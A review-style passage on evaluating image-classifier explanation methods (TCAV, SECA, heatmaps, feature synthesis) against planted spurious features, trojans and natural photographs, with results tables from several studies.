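Concept discovery should help here, but ACE depends on how it segments the images. Adebayo and colleagues found that segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined, and that it didn't work for the stripes or the blur. For the tag, 25% might be enough, because ACE pools segments from about 50 images and a dozen tags could form a cluster. They didn't run the rest of the method, which would have shown whether the tags do.

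The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious features. The table gives median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
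|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works without prior knowledge. But even without a warning, people with TCAV scores gave the spurious network a median rating one point below the normal one, and the warning lowered both medians by one point. The warning may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling the networks apart. Heatmaps also lowered the spurious network's median rating by one point, with or without a warning. So the explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the network.

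*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to this study and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious features. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation. Such measures can show that an explanation contains information about a hidden feature, but people also have to notice and understand that information.

### Describing heatmaps in words

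*What do You Mean?* (2021), by Balayn, Soilis and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, introduces SECA, a method that combines many heatmaps into one global account by having people describe them. SECA computes SmoothGrad heatmaps for a few hundred images. Annotators draw boxes around whatever they recognise in the highlighted regions and name it, for example "cross" with the attribute "orange". Software then merges synonyms and builds a table with one row per image and one column per concept.

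SECA then looks for concepts that go together with the network's answers. It also tests combinations, such as "light and no stripe". Its measure of association is Cramér's V, which for two equally common answers is

$$V=\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{2\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of images with the concept under each answer and $\bar p$ is their average. If a concept is present in 95% of the images the network labels "male" and 5% of those it labels "female", $V$ is 0.9.

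For most of the tests, Balayn and colleagues used photographs of pedestrians, which the network had to classify as male or female. They created four biased versions by adding text to the images:

| Text on images of women | Text on images of men | A top-ranked finding | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Date and time | Hour | 0.93 |
| White date | Yellow date | Yellow year | 0.96 |
| Date; or date, time and city | Date and time; or date and city | No city and no minute | 0.50 |
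| White date; or yellow date and time | Yellow date; or white date and time | Yellow hour | 0.60 |

SECA found all four biases, including the last two, in which no single property of the text predicts the class. In the last version, for example, yellow text, white text, text with a time and text without one all appear on both sexes. The lower values of $V$ don't mean that the network relied less on the text. If the two kinds of text are equally common within each sex, a yellow hour appears on half of the women and none of the men, so $V$ can't be much higher than 0.58 even if the network uses only the text.

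The researchers biased a fifth version by selecting images, without adding anything to them, so that all the men faced the camera and all the women had their backs to it. SECA's top concepts were hair for women and the neck and cheeks for men, whereas ACE mostly returned grey and white patches that could be shirts, hair or background. None of SECA's top concepts was "seen from behind", so a user would have to infer the bias from the combination of hair and faces.

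Balayn and colleagues took a training accuracy close to 1 as evidence that the networks had learned the biases. This is a weaker check than the spurious score, because a network can also fit its training images by memorising them or by using the people in them. Swapping the text between images of men and women would have shown directly whether the networks' answers depended on the text.

The tests also don't include a network that receives images containing the text but doesn't use it. SECA relies on SmoothGrad, one of the heatmap methods that highlighted the tag even for normal networks in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. SECA might therefore list a conspicuous date stamp as a reason even if the network didn't use it.

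*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), a later study of sound recordings, included such a control. Its method also collects concepts that recur in local explanations. The researchers planted five spurious sounds, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. The method clearly identified three of these four and described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that hadn't learned a shortcut.

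In SECA's tests of planted biases, the researchers did the annotation themselves, knowing which biases they had planted. They tested crowd workers separately, on a classifier given extra training on only three classes: lobsters, sharks and tench, a freshwater fish. Photographs of each class have typical backgrounds, and the workers' descriptions revealed the main ones: water for sharks, grass and people for tench, and plates for lobsters.

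In a strict comparison at the finest level of detail, only 48% of the crowd's concepts matched the researchers' concepts, and the crowd found 61% of the researchers' concepts. Part of the gap comes from vocabulary, since the workers wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish". The crowd result is encouraging for unknown features, but it is less certain that only the extra training introduced these background biases. The paper says that the backgrounds weren't relevant to the original network, yet its table for that network lists water at about 0.6 and white plates at 0.31.

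*Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (Balayn, 2023) provides biased image sets with heatmaps and annotations, so others can test their methods on the same material.

### Forks and cicadas

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans of three types in a ResNet-50 that classifies images into all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong answer. To plant each one, they either added the trigger to a small share of the training images or selected images that already contained it, then changed the labels of those images to a randomly chosen target class. The network lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

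| Type of trigger | Example | Images affected in training | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | A jaguar pattern makes it answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

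The success rate is how often the network gives the target answer on validation images with the trigger. It is the check that the network learned the association.

Casper and colleagues first gave 16 heatmap methods images that contained a patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, which uses no information from the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output, beat it consistently.

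They then tested nine feature synthesis methods, which generate or search for images that push the network towards a chosen class. The methods give a global explanation of the class and don't require photographs with the trigger. For each trojan, participants saw a method's ten best images and picked the trigger from eight options. Each of the nine methods had 100 participants, and another 100 saw the images from all methods together.

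With the best single method, people chose the right trigger 49% of the time on average, against 12.5% for guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, 49% correct answers would mean only about 42% recognised it. People did slightly better when shown the output of all nine methods together, but the improvement was not significant. None of the methods revealed the styles.

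This test falls between finding a known feature and finding an unknown one. The methods were given the target class but not the trigger, and the choices shown to participants included the correct answer. In practice, someone would first have to suspect a problem with "cicada", out of 1,000 classes, and then consider forks as the trigger.

A follow-up competition removed the list of options for part of the task. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the network contained four more trojans with secret triggers. Entrants knew the target classes and that the triggers were natural objects.

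| Secret trigger | Target class | Success rate | Entries that found it (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 |
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 |

Two entries found all four trojans. One was TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, who also led the work on Elements. It makes a concept vector from a word instead of example images, by translating CLIP's representation of the word into the network's activations, so it is easy to test a long list of concepts. To find a trojan, TextCAVs ranks the concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network.

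TextCAVs thus partly overcomes TCAV's difficulty with unknown features, because a long list of words may include the right one. The other successful entry, RFLA-Gen2, is an image generator that also set a new record on the original twelve trojans. It too uses a clean network for comparison. Such a network is rarely available for natural biases, because another network trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same bias.

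### Are planted features too easy to find?

Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding real faults. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues call spurious have the same problem, since they score above 0.85, which means that the tag nearly always overrides everything else in the image. The study leaves out networks with scores between 0.1 and 0.85, and many natural biases may fall in this range. In Two4Two, for instance, changing an animal's colour flipped only 7.1% of the answers.

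If planted features are always easier to find than natural ones, a method that misses them will also miss natural ones, as Yang and Kim argued for BAM. Finding the planted features would be less informative, because the method could still miss natural ones. But some natural biases are just as crude as planted ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, much like a hospital tag on an X-ray. Other natural biases are harder to see. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner.

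The results for trojans suggest that strength matters less than the objection assumes. Nobody found the styles, which had success rates of 82 to 100%, while people identified some of the natural objects, which had success rates of only 31 to 43%. Among the secret triggers, more entries found the chair than the potted plant, although the chair was the weakest trigger and the potted plant the strongest. Four triggers are too few to establish a trend, but the styles and the blur are both spread over much of the image, and neither is an object that someone could point to.

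Newer tests vary the strength of one planted feature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a design that adds a coloured square to a share of the training images of dogs, varied from 0 to 100% in 17 steps. Adding the square to ship pictures then shows how much each network relies on it.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut in CelebA faces and COCO-Stuff everyday scenes, using 11 steps. As a network comes to rely on the shortcut, an explanation should give less importance to the real concepts in the image. With the paper's own method, the correlation between the importance of the concepts and a measure of the network's reliance was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model had a correlation of −0.84 on CelebA, because its weights became very large when every image had the shortcut.

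This result suggests that a drop in the importance of all the listed concepts could warn a tester that the network is using a feature that isn't on the list. However, the correlation was measured across a series of 11 networks, so someone with a single network wouldn't know what level of importance to expect, and the warning wouldn't identify the shortcut. Varying how often a feature appears also changes only its strength, so a coloured square in the corner remains a simple feature at every step.

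Planted features may also be easier to recognise as faults because they make little sense. Anyone who sees forks in an explanation of "cicada" knows something is wrong, but plates in an explanation of "lobster" could pass for sensible background. The biases in the Delft image sets are closer to natural ones in this respect. A harder version of the trojan test would use triggers that plausibly belong with their target class, such as flowers for the cicada, and ask people whether the network should be using them.

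## From narrow image sets to ImageNet

The trojan tests show that some methods can find planted features in an ImageNet classifier, but not whether results from simple images carry over to varied ones, which requires running the same test on both. Nicolson and colleagues did this when they compared the consistency of concept vectors on Elements and ImageNet. GIFT covered rendered objects, faces and street scenes, though with different components.

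### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked people to learn to predict a classifier's answers on each of three sets of photographs. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. If the heatmaps had stayed visible, participants could have scored perfectly using maps that merely encoded the answers.

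The researchers measured how much the heatmaps helped with a ratio:

$$\mathrm{Utility}_K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied the same examples without them. The final utility combines the three sessions. If people average 82.5% with heatmaps and 61.6% without, it is about 1.34.

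The first set shows huskies and wolves, and its network relies on backgrounds such as snow and grass. The second shows leaves from two plant families, which people can't tell apart by shape without noticing details such as the veins. The third has ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses. In the two animal sets, half of the pictures were ones the network got wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help people predict its answers.

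Each set had 240 to 242 participants, with about 30 in each of eight groups. One group saw no explanation, six saw different heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
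| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

No method helped with the foxes, and chance is unlikely to be the reason, because each group gave about 630 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error of a group's accuracy would be about 2 percentage points, so a gain as large as the plain gradient's 10 points on leaves would probably have been visible.

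The ranking of the methods also changed between the two sets where heatmaps helped. On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM was the best and the plain gradient was near the bottom, but on leaves the plain gradient tied for first. Grad-CAM's coarse maps can probably highlight a snowy background but not the veins of a leaf.

Colin and colleagues considered three reasons for the failure on foxes. They found that the heatmaps highlighted very similar-looking regions in the two species. A heatmap can show that the network responds to the ears without showing whether it responds to pointed or round ears. The other two reasons were not supported. The heatmaps were no less faithful on foxes, judging by how far the classifier's score fell as the most important pixels were removed, and no more complex, judging by how well they compressed.

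This explanation is plausible, and the similarity of the highlighted regions correlated strongly with low utility. However, the six methods were tested on only three pairs of classes, so the correlation depends largely on differences between three datasets that also differ in other ways. The husky network followed a rule that can be stated in a short sentence. The ResNet-50's mistakes on foxes may follow no such rule, in which case no explanation could have helped much.

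The fox result is also weaker evidence about ImageNet than its label suggests. It concerns one pair of similar animals from a dataset with 1,000 classes, and the researchers chose the pair because the network often got it wrong. If the similarity explanation is right, the difficulty has little to do with natural photographs, and heatmaps should fail just as badly on drawings in which two classes differ only in the colour of one shape.

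The study tested only heatmaps, so it bears only indirectly on global explanations. But participants had to work out a general rule from 15 local explanations, a step that Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid with TCAV. A named concept such as "pointed ears" could supply the missing information, but only if the concept vector represents that concept.

### One classifier, two probe datasets

On photographs, that depends heavily on the example images. Ramaswamy and three colleagues at Princeton University used two probe datasets to explain one classifier, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, contain 19,733 and 10,103 photographs with labels for objects and their parts.

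One of their methods predicts the classifier's output from these labels with a weighted sum. The concepts with the largest weights form the explanation:

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

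The classifier is the same in both columns, so the differences come from the probe datasets. Some are unavoidable, because an explanation can include only concepts that are labeled in the dataset. Others probably reflect what the photographs happen to contain. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why the explanation of a corn field includes a dog.

A second method, NetDissect, labels individual neurons with the concepts that activate them. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal dataset. For example, it labeled one neuron a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

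The concept vectors differed too. For 32 concepts that appear reasonably often, the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078 in the paper's text, or 0.087 in its figure. This is only slightly higher than chance, since random directions in 512 dimensions, the size of a ResNet18's last layer, typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Yet the vectors detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal.

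Two vectors can both detect a concept well and still have low similarity, because many directions can separate the same images. If boxes mostly appear in storerooms in one dataset and in living rooms in the other, each vector can pick up the surroundings common in its dataset. Random variation in training can also make the vectors point in different directions. Training two CAVs on separate halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference is due to the change of dataset.

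Controlled tests rarely involve a mismatch between the training images and the concept images. In Elements, the same program draws both, so they show the same kinds of object in the same surroundings. A CAV that works there has not been tested on a change of dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but concede that few large datasets have concept labels.

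### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

Explaining "bathroom" with "bathtub" suggests that the network first detects the bathtub and then infers the bathroom. If so, bathtubs should be easier to recognise than bathrooms. The Princeton researchers tested this by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of a ResNet18. They scored both concepts and classes by average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks the right images first, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept or class is.

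| Images | Median score, concepts | Median score, classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB bird attributes and species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Broden is a larger collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal. The researchers picked ten scene classes at random, and each had at least one concept among its five most important that was harder than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts scored 39.9% (toilet), 18.8% (shower), 12.6% (countertop), 11.1% (bathtub) and 9.6% (screen door).

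The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network had learned to recognise the scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. However, using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, and a CAV is also a linear classifier. The low scores are therefore a reason to doubt how well CAVs can represent concepts.

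The researchers go further and argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That doesn't follow, because a network can combine several unreliable clues into a reliable answer. If five independent clues each point to the right scene 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. The scene is then easier to recognise than any of the clues, even though the network uses all five.

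Elements avoids this uncertainty because its classes are defined by named concepts, which an accurate network must have learned to distinguish. In contrast, a bathroom isn't defined by a list of fixtures, and a network may recognise one from its tiles and lighting, even if no dataset has labels for them.

### How many concepts people can use

Describing varied images also takes more concepts. One of the Princeton researchers' explanations of "bedroom" has 37. To find out how many concepts people can handle, the researchers showed 125 participants photographs with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or with a set of example images instead. Participants with concepts marked the ones they saw in the photograph. An interface then calculated scores for four possible scenes, and participants guessed which scene the classifier had predicted.

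| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Median time per image | Correct prediction of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not asked | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. This limit rests mainly on what people said they preferred, since 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Their prediction accuracy barely changed between 8 and 32 concepts, so the study doesn't show a point at which explanations stop working.

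The more important result for the move to varied images is that concepts gave only a small advantage, less than 5 points, over example images, even though the study included only photographs for which the explanation and the classifier agreed. The main problem was that participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts in the image, even when there were only eight to look for. A similar test in Elements or Two4Two would mostly avoid this problem because the shapes and colours are easy to see.

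### Generated concept images

An image generator could supply probe images when suitable photographs are scarce. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* tests this with 41 concepts, from "striped" and "leather" to "steeple", each paired with an ImageNet class. The researchers collected 3,860 real concept images and generated 200 images per concept with each of three models: Flux, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They compared the resulting vectors in four networks trained on ImageNet, mostly using Visual-TCAV.

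The vectors from real and generated images had average cosine similarities between 0.54 and 0.59, which the researchers describe as partial alignment. That description may overstate the alignment, because both vectors point away from the same negative images. This alone can produce a similarity of 0.5, as with the skin lesions in Nicolson and colleagues' study. The similarity between vectors for unrelated concepts, such as "striped" and "steeple", would be a better baseline than zero.

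The averages also hide large differences between concepts. For "waffled", all three generators had similarities above 0.8, while for "fin" none exceeded 0.32. For "cloister", Stable Diffusion reached 0.89 but GPT-Image-1 only 0.39.

Generated images of a concept resemble one another more than real ones do. Because of this lack of variety, two vectors from separate batches of generated images were more alike than two from batches of real images, whatever the batch size. Judging a probe dataset by the stability of its vectors would therefore favor generated images, even though that stability doesn't make their explanations agree with those from real photographs.

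The average difference in importance was about 0.04. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* calls this low, but importance scores are themselves small. The first column of this table comes from averaging the 41 scores in the paper's supplement. The second shows how much the scores fell after an image editor removed the concept from the class images.

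| Concept images | Average importance | Average fall after removal | Fall as a share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.071 | 0.031 | 44% |
| Flux | 0.043 | 0.016 | 37% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 41% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.039 | 0.016 | 41% |

Generated images thus gave concepts only about half the importance that real images did. The researchers take the smaller fall after removal as further evidence that generated images miss part of the concept. However, the scores fell by similar proportions (last column), which suggests that the smaller fall is mostly the same finding again.

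Real images are not a fixed standard either. For the class "dalmatian", the study includes the near-synonyms "dotted", with examples from a texture collection, and "spotted", with examples from search engines. With real images, TCAV gave "dotted" a score of 0.17 and "spotted" a score of 0.94. A user testing whether a network recognises dalmatians by their spots could therefore get either answer, depending on the word and image set used.

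### The argument from failure

If explanations of photographs depend on so many choices, it is tempting to rely on controlled tests instead. Sixt and colleagues expect a method that fails on their invented animals to fail on natural images with the same difficulties. Yang and Kim made a similar argument for BAM. For Two4Two, it needs four premises:

1. The animals pose particular difficulties. Colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, and the position of the legs matters only in relation to the spine.
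2. Natural images pose the same difficulties. Sixt and colleagues mention faces, where the features that indicate race and gender overlap, and pose estimation, which depends on distant parts of the image.
3. These difficulties caused the failure.
4. Nothing about natural images makes up for them.

The first two premises are reasonable. The third is doubtful for ICE, which may have failed because Sixt and colleagues had to adapt it to an invertible network. The fourth may not hold either, because a method may depend on the textures, sharp edges and familiar objects in photographs. This premise is easy to overlook because photographs seem harder than drawings in every respect.

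Passing a controlled test supports a much weaker conclusion than failing it. Suppose 40 of 100 methods work on natural images, and all 40 also pass the test. A method that fails then can't be one of the 40. But if half of the other 60 methods pass too, only 40 of the 70 that pass work on natural images, so passing raises a method's chance of working on them from 40% to 57%. If the test is so easy that 54 of the 60 pass, the chance rises only to 43%.

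The asymmetry arises because natural images add difficulties that the controlled test leaves out. A method that can't handle one of these difficulties fails overall, but a method that handles it can still fail on the others. For example, ConExp ranked the biased sets of coloured bars correctly because bias and the network's reliance on colour happened to rise together.

In this calculation, failing the test shows that a method doesn't work on natural images, but only because every method that does work on them passes. Suppose instead that 4 of the 40 methods that work on natural images fail the test because of some peculiarity of the drawings. The test then rejects 34 methods, 12% of which work on natural images. Finding out how often this happens requires running the same methods on both kinds of image.

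### Brain scans and ImageNet

In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tested heatmaps on a narrow image set of brain scans. They used scans of about 45,000 people, all aligned to a standard brain, and trained networks to predict measurements such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain.

The sizes of brain regions tend to be correlated, so a network could estimate the size of the caudate from other regions. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the part of each measurement that they could predict from the rest of the brain and trained the networks to predict the remainder. When they erased the target region from the scans, the networks could no longer predict this remainder ($R^2$ near 0).

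The table shows four of the eight measurements. A method counts as finding the region if the region is among the three that its heatmap highlights most. A false alarm is a strong highlight more than 2 centimetres from the region. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels. The LRP figures are for one of four versions of the method.

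| Predicted measurement | Region found, Grad-CAM | Region found, SmoothGrad | False alarms, LRP | False alarms, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the caudate | 84% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Brightness of the putamen | 0% | 99% | 48% | 1% |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 6% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Thickness of the postcentral gyrus | 14% | 100% | 83% | 22% |

The researchers then tested the methods on a ResNet-50, using 7,769 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, and measured how much of each heatmap fell inside the outline. LRP and Grad-CAM, which had done badly on brain scans, scored high, while SmoothGrad scored lower, reversing the earlier order. Poor results on the narrow set therefore did not predict poor results on ImageNet.

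Siegel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the use of methods designed for natural images. Grad-CAM uses a late layer with a coarse grid, which suits large objects but can blur a small brain structure. LRP's usual settings emphasise edges, but many brain structures have faint boundaries.

The two benchmarks also measure different things. For the brain scans, the researchers checked that the networks needed the target region. For ImageNet, they assumed that the network relies on the object, so a faithful heatmap of a network that recognises sharks by the water would score badly. Grad-CAM may have scored well partly because it highlights objects whether or not the network uses them. Kumar and Ahuja note in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026), the conference version of their paper, that heatmap methods have done well on such substitutes for ground truth and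 still failed later faithfulness checks.

The ground truth for the brain scans also has a weakness. Let $y$ be a region's volume and $g$ the part of it that the rest of the brain predicts. The network has to predict $y-g$. Erasing the region leaves only $g$, which carries no information about $y-g$, so the prediction fails. But when the region is present, the network still benefits from knowing $g$, which it can estimate from the rest of the brain. If the volume is 10 and $g$ is 8, the network should predict 2, but it can't work that out from the region alone.

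A faithful heatmap might therefore highlight other regions too. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that such features, called suppressor variables, can appear in correct explanations. Some of LRP's apparent false alarms may be accurate for this reason. Grad-CAM's failure to find the hippocampus is more clearly an error, since the network could not make its prediction without that region.

The reversal doesn't refute the argument about Two4Two, which concerns natural images with the same difficulties. The argument's second premise fails for brain scans because their faint boundaries and tiny structures are not typical of ImageNet objects. The reversal does count against the simpler idea that image sets form a single scale from easy to hard, since two popular methods did worse on the brain scans than on photographs, even though the scans are narrow and aligned and the target's location is known.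 Anyone who wants to reject a method for ImageNet because it failed on a narrow set has to show that the cause of the failure is also present in ImageNet.

### What changes in natural photographs

Correlated concepts have the best-documented effects of any difference between controlled images and photographs. On Goyal and colleagues' images of bars, an irrelevant colour got a TCAV score of 1.0 when it was correlated with orientation. In Raman and colleagues' masking test, hiding the correct part of the image mattered far more than hiding another part when the images showed independent shapes, but hardly more when they were photographs of birds.

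The evidence on clutter is mixed. In the Princeton study, "tennis court" (74.0%) and "ruins" (64.3%), which tend to fill a photograph, were much easier to learn than "cup" (1.3%). But cups are also small and vary in shape, and "desert", which also fills a photograph, scored only 17.3%. The generated concept images don't show a simple effect of clutter either. Averaged over the three generators, the similarity between real and generated vectors was 0.64 for ImageNet objects, which usually have surroundings, and 0.58 for textures that fill the frame. None of these studies varied clutter on its own. A simple way to test its effect would be to add objects to Elements images while leaving the target object unchanged.

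Researchers have measured the amount of label noise more clearly than its effect. Bader and colleagues found a mismatch between CUB's species labels and the labels on individual photographs. This could be one reason bird attributes seemed so hard to learn in the Princeton study, since even a perfect detector would disagree with many of the labels. Deliberately mislabelling some of the concept images in a controlled dataset would show how quickly the explanations get worse.

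User studies largely avoid the problem of many classes. Colin and colleagues used two classes at a time to keep the task manageable, and Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants four of the classifier's 365. Their results can't show whether people could use explanations to predict the output of a classifier with hundreds of classes. Kumar and Ahuja's test, however, covers every class in its dataset, which is partly why most methods did so badly on it.

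Missing ground truth affects the evaluation of explanations more than the explanations themselves. Baniecki and colleagues showed with chest X-rays that agreement with human markings depends on both the network and the explanation method. Faithfulness scores need no annotation, but in the comparison of huskies, leaves and foxes, heatmaps that scored higher on faithfulness were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. That may be because faithful maps are harder to read, or because deleting pixels is a poor test of faithfulness. Photographs have no known rule that could distinguish between these two possibilities.
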